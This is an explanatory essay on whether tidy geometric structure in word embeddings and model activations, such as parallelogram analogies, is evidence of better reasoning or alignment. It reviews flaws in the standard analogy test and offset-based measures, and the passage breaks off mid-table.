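# Is Geometric Regularity in a Model's Activations Evidence of Better Reasoning or Alignment?

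## What is geometric regularity, and what could it be evidence of?

A neural network represents words, images and situations as lists of numbers, called vectors. Each vector marks a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and the thousands of numbers that a large language model computes for a single word fix one in a space with thousands of dimensions. Geometric regularity means a tidy arrangement of these points. The best-known example is word pairs such as man and woman or king and queen, where the second word always lies at the same distance and in the same direction from the first. Researchers have found such arrangements in many networks, and some have taken them as a sign that a network reasons well, has formed an abstract concept, or will learn human values more safely.

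The vectors are either embeddings or activations. An embedding, in the older sense of the term, is a fixed vector for a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe produce one for every word in a vocabulary by counting or predicting which words occur near each other in a large body of text. An activation, which many papers call a "hidden state", is a vector that a network computes anew for each input. A language model processes its input in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces new activations. The word "king" therefore has one vector at layer 7 and another at layer 21, and both depend on context, such as whether the sentence is about chess.

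### The parallelogram rule

In an invented two-dimensional space, suppose man is at (1,0), woman at (1,1), king at (4,0) and queen at (4,1). The first number might stand for rank and the second for gender, though single coordinates in a real network seldom have such neat meanings. The offset from man to woman is the difference between their vectors, (1,1) − (1,0) = (0,1). Adding it to king gives (4,0) + (0,1) = (4,1), which is queen, so the four points form a parallelogram. More generally, under the parallelogram rule, the analogy A:B::C:D ("A is to B as C is to D") holds when B − A + C is at or near D.

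Real vectors do not fit the rule exactly, so applying it requires a measure of closeness. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is calculated as the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. If queen were at (4.5, 0.8), the offset from king to queen would be (0.5, 0.8), and its cosine with the offset from man to woman would be 0.8/0.94, or about 0.85. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so man and king, which point the same way, have a cosine of exactly 1 in this example even though they are three units apart.

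Any two points in a geometric space have an offset, the vector from one to the other. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths note in *Parallelograms revisited* that the length and direction of this vector completely describe the relation between the points. Since every pair has an offset, the one from king to queen is informative only if other pairs with the same relation have nearly the same offset.

### Where it came from

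*A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) introduced the rule as a psychological account of how people solve analogies. It used a map of thirty mammals by Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different each pair was, then placed the animals in three dimensions so that distances matched the ratings. The dimensions roughly corresponded to size, ferocity and humanness. For a problem such as rat:pig::goat:?, the rule gives an ideal point, pig − rat + goat, and predicts that people will favour the available animal nearest to it. Thirty-five students ranked four candidates in each of thirty such problems. The nearest candidate received 70.9% of first choices and the farthest 4.6%, whereas guessing would have given each 25%.

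In another experiment, students learned about three made-up animals purely by analogy. One, the "bof", belonged between elephant and camel. The students then rated how different each invented animal was from the real ones, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with distances on the map.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson claimed less for the parallelogram rule than some of its later users did. They saw that it fails for hierarchies, since the word "animal" has no obvious place among the individual animals. They held only that whatever procedure people follow gives the same answers as the rule, which leaves open whether people mentally add and subtract vectors.

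Forty years later, the pattern turned up in word embeddings. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Nobody trained these networks on analogies, yet king − man + woman came out closest to queen, as earlier work had found with another network. Mikolov and colleagues built a test on this, with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar (big:bigger::small:?). They counted only the exact expected word as correct and excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. One of their new designs, skip-gram, scored 55% on the meaning questions, compared with 9% for an older network trained on the same text.

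They also wrote that they believed accuracy on the test should correlate with the usefulness of the vectors for certain applications. This is an early version of the capability reading, which takes better parallelograms as a sign of a better model. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) and other papers showed that the test was flawed, but people continued to judge models by their geometry.

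Recent work applies the same reasoning to activations. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) tracks the hidden states of Qwen3 and LLaMA3 language models as they process written deductions. The states cluster by topic and language, but the changes from one state to the next are similar when the deductions share the same logic. The paper presents this as evidence that training on next-word prediction can support genuine understanding of language. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2, the vectors for corresponding items in an analogy match only weakly at layer 7 but align by layer 21.

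### Why regularity looks like a good sign

If a single direction leads from man to woman, from king to queen and from actor to actress, then the network has in some sense represented the relation separately from the individual pairs, and the relation should carry over to pairs it was not learned from. In the invented example, suppose someone fits a straight line to separate female words from male ones, using only man, woman and king. The line with the widest margin is horizontal, at height 0.5, and it places queen on the correct side even though queen was not used in the fitting. A line fitted to the same three words to separate royals from commoners is vertical, at 2.5, and also places queen correctly. If queen were at (4,−1) instead, the gender line would put it on the wrong side.

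Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They asked what structure a vision model's embeddings must have for classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. An embedding here is the single vector the model computes for a whole image. For example, a model that has seen many cats on people should still recognize a person on a cat. They also required classifiers trained on different permitted samples to make the same predictions. They proved that, for linear classifiers trained with a standard method on concepts with two values each, the embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be at right angles. The four invented words have this form. Uselis and colleagues found this structure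 only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of vision models, and the models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

This theorem is about the best theoretical support that the optimistic reading has, but it applies only to simple classifiers that a researcher attaches to an embedding, under idealized conditions. It doesn't cover how many models that reason badly show the same geometry.

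Having one consistent direction for a concept is easily confused with a weaker property, which is that a linear classifier can read the concept off the vectors. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes the two. If queen is moved to (7,1), the horizontal line at 0.5 still separates the male and female words perfectly, but the king–queen offset becomes (3,1), and its cosine with the man–woman offset is only 0.32.

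Even that 0.32 depends on the choice of units. Shrink the first axis tenfold and the two offsets become (0,1) and (0.3,1), with a cosine of 0.96, although every linear classifier has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe the general problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as directions, is a family of claims: that a relation has a constant offset, that a linear classifier can recover a property, that an activation is a sum of many feature directions. None of these claims needs angles, yet much of the evidence for them consists of cosines. At some points inside a language model, cosines depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights is used. For example, one can rewrite the weights that produce the "queries" and "keys" of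 attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, so that angles there change while the model computes exactly the same function. The same rewriting leaves the main channel between layers unchanged, so this objection does not apply to cosines measured there.

### Three targets and three claims

People hope to learn about a model's capability, abstraction or alignment from its geometry. Capability is how well the model performs tasks. Abstraction is whether it represents a variable separately from particular cases, so that what it learns in some cases transfers to others. Alignment is whether its behaviour and goals match what people intend.

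The argument from reusable directions most directly supports a claim about abstraction. It supports a claim about capability only if the tasks in question depend on that abstraction, since a model might represent gender cleanly and still be very bad at arithmetic. The link to alignment is weaker still, because a model that represents "harmful" cleanly is better able both to avoid harm and to cause it deliberately.

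Whatever the target, a report of a pattern can support three claims of different strength. The weakest is that the pattern is present beyond a null baseline, which is the score the measure gives when the structure it is meant to detect has been removed. Researchers often get this baseline by shuffling the pairs. If the gender axis of the invented example is stretched so that woman is at (1,10) and queen is at (4,10), the offsets of the correct pairs have a cosine of 1. But the offsets of the wrong pairs, man–queen and king–woman, are (3,10) and (−3,10), and their cosine is still 0.83. A score of 0.83 would therefore show only that male words lie in one region and female words in another, not that the pairs are correctly matched.

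It is a stronger claim to say that the model uses the pattern, and looking at vectors cannot establish it. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as adding the direction (then called a steering vector) to an activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Regularity alone is weak evidence that the model uses the pattern. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that factors inessential to the computation, such as which features a network learns most easily in training, can shape its representations. It adds that two signals may matter equally to a system even though one changes the activations far less.

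A third claim is that the pattern separates better models from worse ones. Testing it requires a comparison across models, and it can be false even when the other two claims are true. If every network trained on English text has a gender parallelogram and uses it, the parallelogram doesn't help us choose between them. The pattern can also correlate with model quality even if the models don't use it. In experiments by Mikolov and colleagues, accuracy on a subset of the analogy questions rose from 13.4% for 50-dimensional vectors trained on 24 million words to 50.4% for 600-dimensional vectors trained on 783 million. Anything else that improves with size and data would rise too, so it would correlate with analogy accuracy whether or not the models used the parallelograms.

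### Evidence as a ratio

How much a pattern should change our belief that a model reasons well depends on the probability of seeing the pattern if the model reasons well, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model does not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of good reasoners show a certain pattern. If 80% of poor reasoners also show it, the ratio is about 1.1, and finding the pattern in a model should raise someone's confidence that it reasons well from 50% to 53%. If only 9% of poor reasoners show it, the ratio is 10 and confidence should rise from 50% to 91%. The difference comes entirely from the rate among poor reasoners. A study that finds a parallelogram in one impressive model bears on the rate among good reasoners but provides almost no information about the rate among poor ones. Estimating that second rate requires weak models, untrained networks or shuffled data.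 If parallelograms follow from ordinary statistics of text, poor reasoners will have them too.

If 90% of good reasoners and 80% of poor ones show the pattern, failing to find it should lower confidence that a model reasons well from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than finding it would bring. Suppose that something like the theorem of Uselis and colleagues held for reasoning in general, so that no model could reason well without the geometry. The absence of the geometry would then rule out good reasoning, but finding it would raise confidence only to 56% if 80% of poor reasoners still showed it.

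### Three meanings of "alignment"

Much confusion in this literature comes from two uses of the word "alignment". In AI safety, alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and goals and what people intend. Muttenthaler and colleagues define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. In a typical study, people rate how similar various pictures are, and researchers compare these ratings with the similarities between a model's vectors for the same pictures. Representational similarity analysis is the best-known method of this kind. The systems can also be two monkeys or two networks, and the comparison need not involve anyone's intentions.

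Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, use "alignment" in yet another sense. Their "parallelogram alignment" is the cosine between B − A and D − C for a single completed analogy. They mostly compute it in GloVe for language models' answers. In those cases, a high score describes the answer but doesn't show what the model's own activations look like. A model could score well on parallelogram alignment while having representations unlike any person's and pursuing aims its developers would object to.

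Two papers give reasons to connect representational alignment with alignment in the safety sense. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use, so a system that uses different concepts will misinterpret what they want. The paper formalizes this argument for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their actions. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) supports the connection with experiments in which agents whose representations agreed more closely with human ones took fewer unsafe actions while learning a person's values.

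Muttenthaler and colleagues are more cautious. They write that two systems can produce matching outputs from different representations, and that systems with similar representations early in processing can still produce different outputs. Representational alignment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs, though they still think it is worth studying as one tool among others. Their disagreement with Rane and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because a model could match human choices in every case tested while relying on very different concepts, and the argument about shared concepts matters for the untested cases. That argument makes shared concepts necessary for shared values, so a model without them is cause for worry, but it doesn't show that a model with them will share our values.

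## What did the word-analogy test measure?

Since 2013, researchers have usually looked for parallelograms in word embeddings with the kind of test that Mikolov and colleagues introduced. Each question supplies three words of an analogy A:B::C:D. A program then answers with

*the word W, other than A, B or C, for which cos(W, B − A + C) is highest,*

and scores a point only if W is D. Many papers call this standard analogy test 3CosAdd, and have taken a high score to mean that the embedding encodes relations as consistent offsets.

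The formula, however, picks the permitted word nearest to a landing point without comparing the offset from A to B with the offset from C to D. The score therefore also depends on which words happen to lie near that point and which of them the rules exclude.

### A correct answer without a parallelogram

Suppose A is at (0,10), B at (1,10), C at (10,0) and D at (10,1). The offset from A to B is (1,0) and the offset from C to D is (0,1). These offsets are at right angles, so the four points are far from forming a parallelogram.

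Adding the first offset to C gives (11,0). C points in exactly that direction, with a cosine of 1, but the rules exclude it because it appears in the question. D has the next highest cosine at 0.995, followed by B at 0.10 and A at 0, so the program answers D and scores a point.

This small embedding would have scored the same point without the offset, because D is C's nearest neighbour. Even subtracting the offset from C, which gives (9,0), leaves D as the nearest permitted word. The test therefore shows only that C and D are close together in this embedding.

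### How far one can get without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, checked how often real embeddings behave like this. The study used three word2vec embeddings that differed only in whether training used two, five or ten words of context on each side of a word. Linzen tested them on the 14 categories of questions from Mikolov and colleagues, first applying the formula with no words excluded. In the five-word embedding, the nearest word to B − A + C was C in 93% of cases, B in 5%, and any other word, including the correct answer, in the remaining 2%.

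Accuracy in the same embedding was 60% with the usual exclusions. Linzen compared the full method with simpler baselines that should fail if correct answers depend on the offset. One baseline ignored A and B and returned the word nearest to C, and it answered 70% of the plurals questions (banana:bananas) correctly. Another moved from C in the opposite direction to the offset and still answered 45% correctly. A correct answer to such a question may show only that a noun's plural lies close to its singular. But the full method beat these baselines in every category, and the baselines did poorly on superlatives such as great:greatest, where a correct answer depends more on the offset.

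Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from Illinois to Chicago is the negative of the offset from Chicago to Illinois, so a test of parallel offsets should give about the same score in both directions. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For US cities, it was 69% when the answer was a state and 17% when the answer was a city. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing a state, which means their offsets can hardly all be the same. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, which match countries one to one. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the baseline that ignores the offset. Much of the asymmetry therefore seems to come from which other words lie near the words in the question.

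Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers makes a program better at solving analogies, but its success is then weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged, because the rule is part of the program and not the embedding. The rule is still reasonable for the task. Linzen grants that people would also rule out answers such as "man is to woman as king is to king".

The baselines also don't show that offsets are irregular. If C's nearest neighbour is D, the program will usually get the question right whether or not the offsets are parallel, so the question provides very little evidence for or against parallel offsets.

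### Near answers and far answers

Rogers and colleagues examined the role of distance with a larger test set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 98,000 questions on 40 relations, ten from each of four types: inflection (follow:followed), derivation (mad:madness), encyclopedic knowledge (Athens:Greece) and lexical relations such as synonyms and opposites. Mikolov and colleagues' set has fewer and easier relations.

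GloVe vectors answered 59.5% of the inflection questions correctly, 26.3% of the encyclopedic ones, 10.2% of the lexical ones and 8.2% of the derivation ones. (The paper's main text gives three of these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, mistakenly adding percent signs to proportions. The appendix has the right figures.) Rogers and colleagues then sorted the questions by the cosine between C, the word in the question, and D, the word the program had to find.

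| Cosine between C and D | Accuracy with GloVe | Accuracy with word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

This slope is steep, but it mixes different relations. Inflected forms of a word are close to each other, and their offsets might also be more regular than those of, say, synonyms. If so, a difference in regularity could be mistaken for an effect of distance.

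Another example avoids this problem by keeping C and D fixed. The program had to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offset from each of ten pairs, such as tell:retell and adjust:readjust. Only apply:reapply returned "remarry". The other nine returned "marrying" three times, "marries" three times, and "fiancée", "betrothed" and "eloped" once each. Since the distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same throughout, the different answers must come from differences among the offsets. So for this prefix, at least, the offsets are irregular, and the program mostly returned some other neighbour of "marry".

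Excluding the question's own words can also make the score too low. In snow:white::sugar:?, the right answer is "white", which the program isn't allowed to give. For GloVe, accuracy was about 60% when the cosine between B and D was between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 10% when it was above 0.9. The range above 0.9 includes the questions where B and D are the same word.

A low score also doesn't mean that the embedding lacks the information. Rogers and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the kind of word wanted, such as words for women, and then picked a word of that kind close to C. This method answered 44.3% of the BATS questions correctly with GloVe, compared with 26.1% for the standard test. Allowing the question's own words as answers barely changed this method's score (44.7%) but cut the standard test's score to 6.0%.

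### What the score is made of

Some algebra explains why nearness matters so much. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all word vectors have length 1, the standard test chooses the word W with the highest value of

cos(W, C) − cos(W, A) + cos(W, B).

To complete an analogy A:B::C:?, the test selects a word that is similar to B and C and different from A. One large similarity can outweigh the others. For London:England::Baghdad:?, a word2vec embedding gave the Iraqi city Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq was slightly more similar to England (0.153 against 0.130), since both are countries, but Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631).

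Levy and Goldberg also compared the offsets directly, choosing the W for which W − C points most nearly in the same direction as B − A. Accuracy fell from 62.70% to 14.51% on the questions of Mikolov and colleagues, and from 53.98% to 9.26% on another set, made up of grammar questions. A method that compares only directions can choose words that are far from C. For man:woman::king:?, it is likely to choose a word for someone female but not necessarily royal.

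On a third set of questions, which supplied a list of related word pairs to rank, comparing directions scored 44.77%, better than the standard test's 38.49%. It seems that nearness narrows the vocabulary to a few candidates and direction then helps choose among them. Even 14.51% is far above chance with 189,533 words to choose from, so the directions carry some information about the relation.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split up the score in a way that isolates the offsets. Write o₁ for the offset B − A and o₂ for the offset D − C. The landing point is then C + o₁, and D is C + o₂. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is the product

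(C + o₁)·D = C·D + o₁·o₂ + o₁·C.

The first term reflects how similar C and D are. The second reflects how similar the two offsets are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect which word is chosen.

In the example with offsets at right angles, the terms are 100, 0 and 10, so D scores 110 without any contribution from offset similarity. The first term, the within-pair similarity, also dominates when the parallelogram is perfect. With man at (1,0), woman at (1,1), king at (4,0) and queen at (4,1), the terms are 16, 1 and 0. Fournier and colleagues computed the average terms for all forty BATS relations in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The within-pair term was large, and the offset term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

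They consider within-pair similarity only partly a nuisance. They credit Levy and Goldberg with the point that if France and Paris differ mainly in that one is the capital of the other, the two words should be similar in other respects. But two words can also be similar without any such regular difference between them.

The same algebra explains why C nearly always scores highest when the rules allow it as an answer. For vectors of length 1, D scores higher than C only if o₁·o₂ is greater than 1 − cos(C, D). If the two offsets are equally long, this means the cosine between them must be above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was about 0.30 for inflections and lower for the other three types.

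The offset's length cancels out in the condition above, and Fournier and colleagues found that offsets in word2vec were about as long as the word vectors themselves. The offset moves the landing point a long way, but in a direction where there are no words, so C remains the nearest one. This corrects an earlier explanation by Rogers and colleagues, who suggested that the offset is usually too small to move the landing point away from C.

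Excluding the question's words makes the test too easy to pass without parallel offsets, but allowing all words as answers doesn't make it a good test of regularity either, because it then becomes too hard to pass with roughly parallel ones. Offsets with an average cosine of 0.3 would fail most of the time, even though they might reflect a real pattern, since unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space have cosines near 0. Whether a cosine of 0.3 is meaningful depends on the null baseline.

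### Parallel lines in a plot

Papers on word embeddings often support the score with a plot in which, for example, the lines from countries to their capitals are parallel. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, argues that such plots prove very little. They usually come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and projects the points onto them.

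Suppose someone applies the method only to the vectors for countries and capitals, and the countries form one cluster and the capitals another. The direction of greatest variation will tend to run from one cluster to the other. Every line from a country to a capital will then cross the page in roughly the same direction, even if the lines join France to Beijing and China to Paris. As with the stretched gender axis in the invented example, the lines are parallel because the clusters are separate, whether or not the pairs are correct.

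Applying the method to the entire vocabulary causes the opposite problem. The two directions along which words vary most may have nothing to do with capitals. The lines of interest might be almost perpendicular to the page, in which case parallel offsets would show up in the picture only by luck.

Schluter uses a thought experiment to show that words can cluster without forming matched pairs. Training places words with similar contexts near each other, so words for nationals such as "Dane" and "Frenchman" form one group and names of languages such as "Danish" and "French" form another. Swapping only the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" leaves the average similarity within each group unchanged but breaks the analogy between Dane:Danish and Frenchman:French. Grouping similar words together therefore doesn't guarantee parallelograms, and any that appear need a further explanation.

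### Does a higher score mean a more regular embedding?

People also used the test to choose between embeddings, and its flaws could reverse the ranking. Of the three embeddings Linzen compared, the one with a two-word window had the lowest accuracy, 53%, compared with 60% and 58% for the others. But the baseline of returning C's nearest neighbour was right only about 11% of the time in that embedding, compared with about 24% and 25% in the others. The lowest-scoring embedding therefore beat the baseline by the largest margin, so on Linzen's reading it provided the most evidence of consistent offsets. The margin is a rough guide, because some of the questions the baseline gets right may also have parallel offsets.

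Schluter's results for GloVe vectors of different sizes show a similar reversal. On the questions of Mikolov and colleagues, accuracy rose from 46.2% with 50 dimensions to 63.2% with 100 and 71.9% with 300. When the program could return words from the question, accuracy was 30.4%, 33.5% and 19.4%, so the largest vectors went from most to least accurate. Most programs also scale all vectors to length 1 before the test. Without this scaling, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 20.6% for the 50-dimensional vectors, but by only about 7 points for the 300-dimensional ones.

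Fournier and colleagues compared six embeddings on BATS. Two of them, dict2vec and Numberbatch, draw on dictionaries or other sources of knowledge besides ordinary text. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, they used the fixed vectors that the models assign to words before taking context into account. These are the scores on inflection questions:

| Embedding | Question's words excluded | Question's words allowed |
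|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 22.4% |
| BERT | 56.8% | 1.8% |
| dict2vec | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-2 | 11.9% | 1.9% |

Numberbatch ranks fifth of six embeddings with the usual exclusions and narrowly first without them. Neither is a very reliable ranking of regularity, given the algebra of both versions of the test. But the choice of which words to exclude has nothing to do with the embeddings, so it should not change their order this much.

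The test is still in use, although these criticisms are well known. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls analogies a popular benchmark for showing that embeddings encode more than word similarity. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) ran BATS with the usual exclusions on vectors they obtained by feeding single words into large language models. With vectors from LLaMA3, the standard method answered 7.9% of inflection questions correctly, compared with 10.0% for a baseline that only looks for the nearest neighbour of one of the question's words. The baseline also scored higher on the other three types of question for LLaMA3, and on all four types for Mistral and OLMo.

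Vectors from OpenAI's ada-002, a model built to produce embeddings, gave very different results. They scored 76.1% on inflections, against 27.6% for the baseline, so the arithmetic clearly helped there. On lexical relations they scored 9.7%, almost the same as the baseline's 9.0%.

LLaMA3 scored 5.0% over all of BATS, while the much older word2vec scored 32.3%. This result would be absurd if the score measured how well a model handles language. The gap may partly reflect the choice of vector, since Mahajan and colleagues took the last hidden state for a word without any context. They decline to call any of the embeddings better than another, citing the problems found by Linzen and by Fournier and colleagues.

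The tendency to return a word from the question also appears in language models' activations. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) applied the parallelogram rule to activations from Llama 2. When the rule failed on tasks such as turning "code" into "coding", the nearest word was often one of the words already in the sum.

### Man is to doctor as woman is to what?

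Outside the field, the test is best known for its results on social bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used analogies to expose gender stereotypes in word embeddings and proposed a way to remove them. Its questionnaire for human raters gives "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype. Analogies like this soon became the standard illustration of prejudice in language technology.

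Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual program cannot answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. "Doctor" is in the question, so the rules exclude it, even though it is arguably the answer one would expect from an unbiased embedding. They changed the program to allow it and repeated the well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

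| Query | Question's words excluded | Question's words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The exclusion explains why the answer wasn't "doctor", but not why the next word was "nurse" rather than, say, "surgeon". A stereotype might be the reason, or "nurse" might simply be one of the words closest to "doctor", regardless of the offset's direction. One could check this by looking at the neighbours of "doctor", as in Linzen's baseline, or by swapping "he" and "she". Nissim and colleagues note that people usually ask the question in only one direction.

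The answer "doctor" doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased, either. When the program was allowed to answer with words from the question, its accuracy on Mikolov and colleagues' ordinary analogy questions fell from 71% to 21%, mostly because it gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". A program that repeats "king" would probably also repeat "doctor", however many stereotypes the embedding contained.

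The question about kings also differs from the one about doctors in having an agreed answer, "queen", so an error is easy to recognize. Nobody has said what the unbiased completion of the question about doctors would be if "doctor" is not allowed, so it is hard to say what a biased completion is. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* concludes that people should not put such a question to a program that cannot return "doctor", or at least should not call the embedding biased because of the answer.

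Bolukbasi and colleagues also used another method, which compares the directions of the offsets and requires the two words of the new pair to lie within a certain distance of each other. This gives the researcher less influence over the query, but the result depends on the settings. For man, woman and doctor, the method gives "midwife" with the original distance limit and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. With 10,000 words it gives "nurse", and with 100,000 it gives "gynecologist", which is the 51,839th most frequent word and so was just outside the original vocabulary. A slightly stricter distance limit with the original vocabulary gives "doctors". The analogy in the paper's title came from the standard test, not this method.

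Selective reporting added to the problem. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the query, and the program had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through the top answers for biased ones and found some even with the query reversed. In later versions they corrected the error and changed some of the queries. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the new analogies with the standard test, the reported word, "warzone", ranked about 7,172nd on average.

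Nissim and colleagues say firmly that embeddings do encode human biases, as studies using other methods have found. They object that analogies may exaggerate some biases and hide others. Even so, the old examples persist. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), which criticizes how researchers think about gender when they look for bias, still presents the homemaker analogy as a discovery about word embeddings.

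## Was there real regularity once the artifacts were removed?

Given the flaws of the standard analogy test, word embeddings might contain no consistent offsets, or they might contain offsets that the test measures badly. Some critics did not distinguish these possibilities. Schluter argued that unless the programs that produce embeddings build in an assumption about analogies, any analogies that appear do so more or less by chance. Rogers and colleagues argued against "linguistic regularities" both as a benchmark and as a model of how embeddings represent relations. Linzen made the narrower claim that a high score is poor evidence of consistent offsets. Fournier and colleagues pointed out the ambiguity and tried to resolve it by measuring the offsets directly instead of searching the vocabulary for an answer.

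### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

They proposed two measures. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all word pairs in one relation. For N pairs with offsets o₁ to o_N, it is

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) × the sum of cos(oᵢ, oⱼ) over all i ≠ j.

The measure equals 1 if all the offsets point the same way and is about 0 if their directions are unrelated. It doesn't depend on which word lies nearest to a landing point, so the rules about excluded words don't affect it.

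The length of the offsets doesn't affect the OCS either, so it tests for something slightly weaker than a parallelogram. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) gives the example of run:running and scream:screaming. If the two offsets are parallel but one is longer, the four words form a trapezoid.

A high OCS can still come from clusters alone, just as parallel lines in a plot can. The pairing consistency score (PCS) therefore compares the correct pairs with false ones made from the same words:

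1. Compute the cosine between every two offsets of the correct pairs. Fifty pairs give 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words among them, so that no word keeps its true partner. Compute the same 1,225 cosines for these false pairs.
3. Calculate how well the size of a cosine separates the correct set from the shuffled set, using the area under the curve (explained below).
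4. Repeat this with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

The curve plots the share of correct-pair cosines above a threshold against the share of shuffled-pair cosines above it, as the threshold moves along the scale of cosines. The area under the curve is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the correct set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means that every correct cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 means that this measure doesn't distinguish the two sets. Below 0.5, the correct offsets tend to be less parallel than the shuffled ones.

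The two measures can give very different results, as a small invented example shows. Suppose three countries are at (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2), and their capitals, in the same order, are at (10,1), (10,2) and (10,0). If each capital is used once, there are only two ways to give every country a wrong capital.

| Pairing | Offsets | Cosines between them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (10,1), (10,1), (10,−2) | 1, 0.956, 0.956 |
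| Shuffle 1 | (10,2), (10,−1), (10,−1) | 1, 0.956, 0.956 |
| Shuffle 2 | (10,0), (10,0), (10,0) | 1, 1, 1 |

The OCS of the correct pairs is 0.97, which is nearly perfect, but shuffle 1 has exactly the same cosines, so the area under the curve is 0.5. Against shuffle 2, the correct cosine is tied in three of the nine comparisons and lower in the other six. Counting each tie as half gives an area of 1.5/9, or 0.17. The PCS is the average of 0.5 and 0.17, or about 0.33, well below chance. Adding the average offset, (10,0), to each country leads to the wrong capital all three times.

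If shuffle 2 were the correct pairing instead, the OCS would rise only from 0.97 to 1, but the PCS would rise from 0.33 to 0.83. (It would fall short of 1 because each of the other pairings happens to contain two identical offsets.)

The offsets in all three rows of the table add up to (30,0) because their sum is always the sum of the capitals minus the sum of the countries. The average offset is therefore the same for every pairing, so it carries no information about the pairing. Only the scatter around the average changes. Correct pairs have less scatter than shuffled ones if each word lies close to its own partner once the shift shared by the whole class is removed.

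Nearness within pairs, which distorts the standard test, is therefore part of pairing consistency. Fournier and colleagues found a higher pairing consistency score (PCS) for relations whose words are more similar within pairs. But nearness alone isn't enough. Synonyms lie close together without any common shift, so their offsets point in all directions.

An average offset can also be useful without carrying information about pairs. *[b] = [d]* (2026) studies neural networks trained on recorded speech and computes a "voicing" direction as the average activation for voiced consonants minus the average for unvoiced ones. Adding more of this direction to the activations for a [b], and converting the result back into sound, made the voicing start earlier. This is good evidence of a direction for a class of sounds, but not of a consistent offset between individual pairs, because any one-to-one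 pairing of the consonants would have produced the same average.

### Regular offsets in word2vec

Fournier and colleagues applied both measures to the word2vec embedding trained on Google News, using the forty relations of BATS. They also built several kinds of artificial relation as null baselines. For one, they shuffled the second words within each relation. For another, they took the first words from one relation and the second words from a different one, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. These are the averages for each type of relation, with the mismatched relations drawn from the same type:

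| Relation type | PCS, real pairs | OCS, real pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | OCS, mismatched classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.851 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 |
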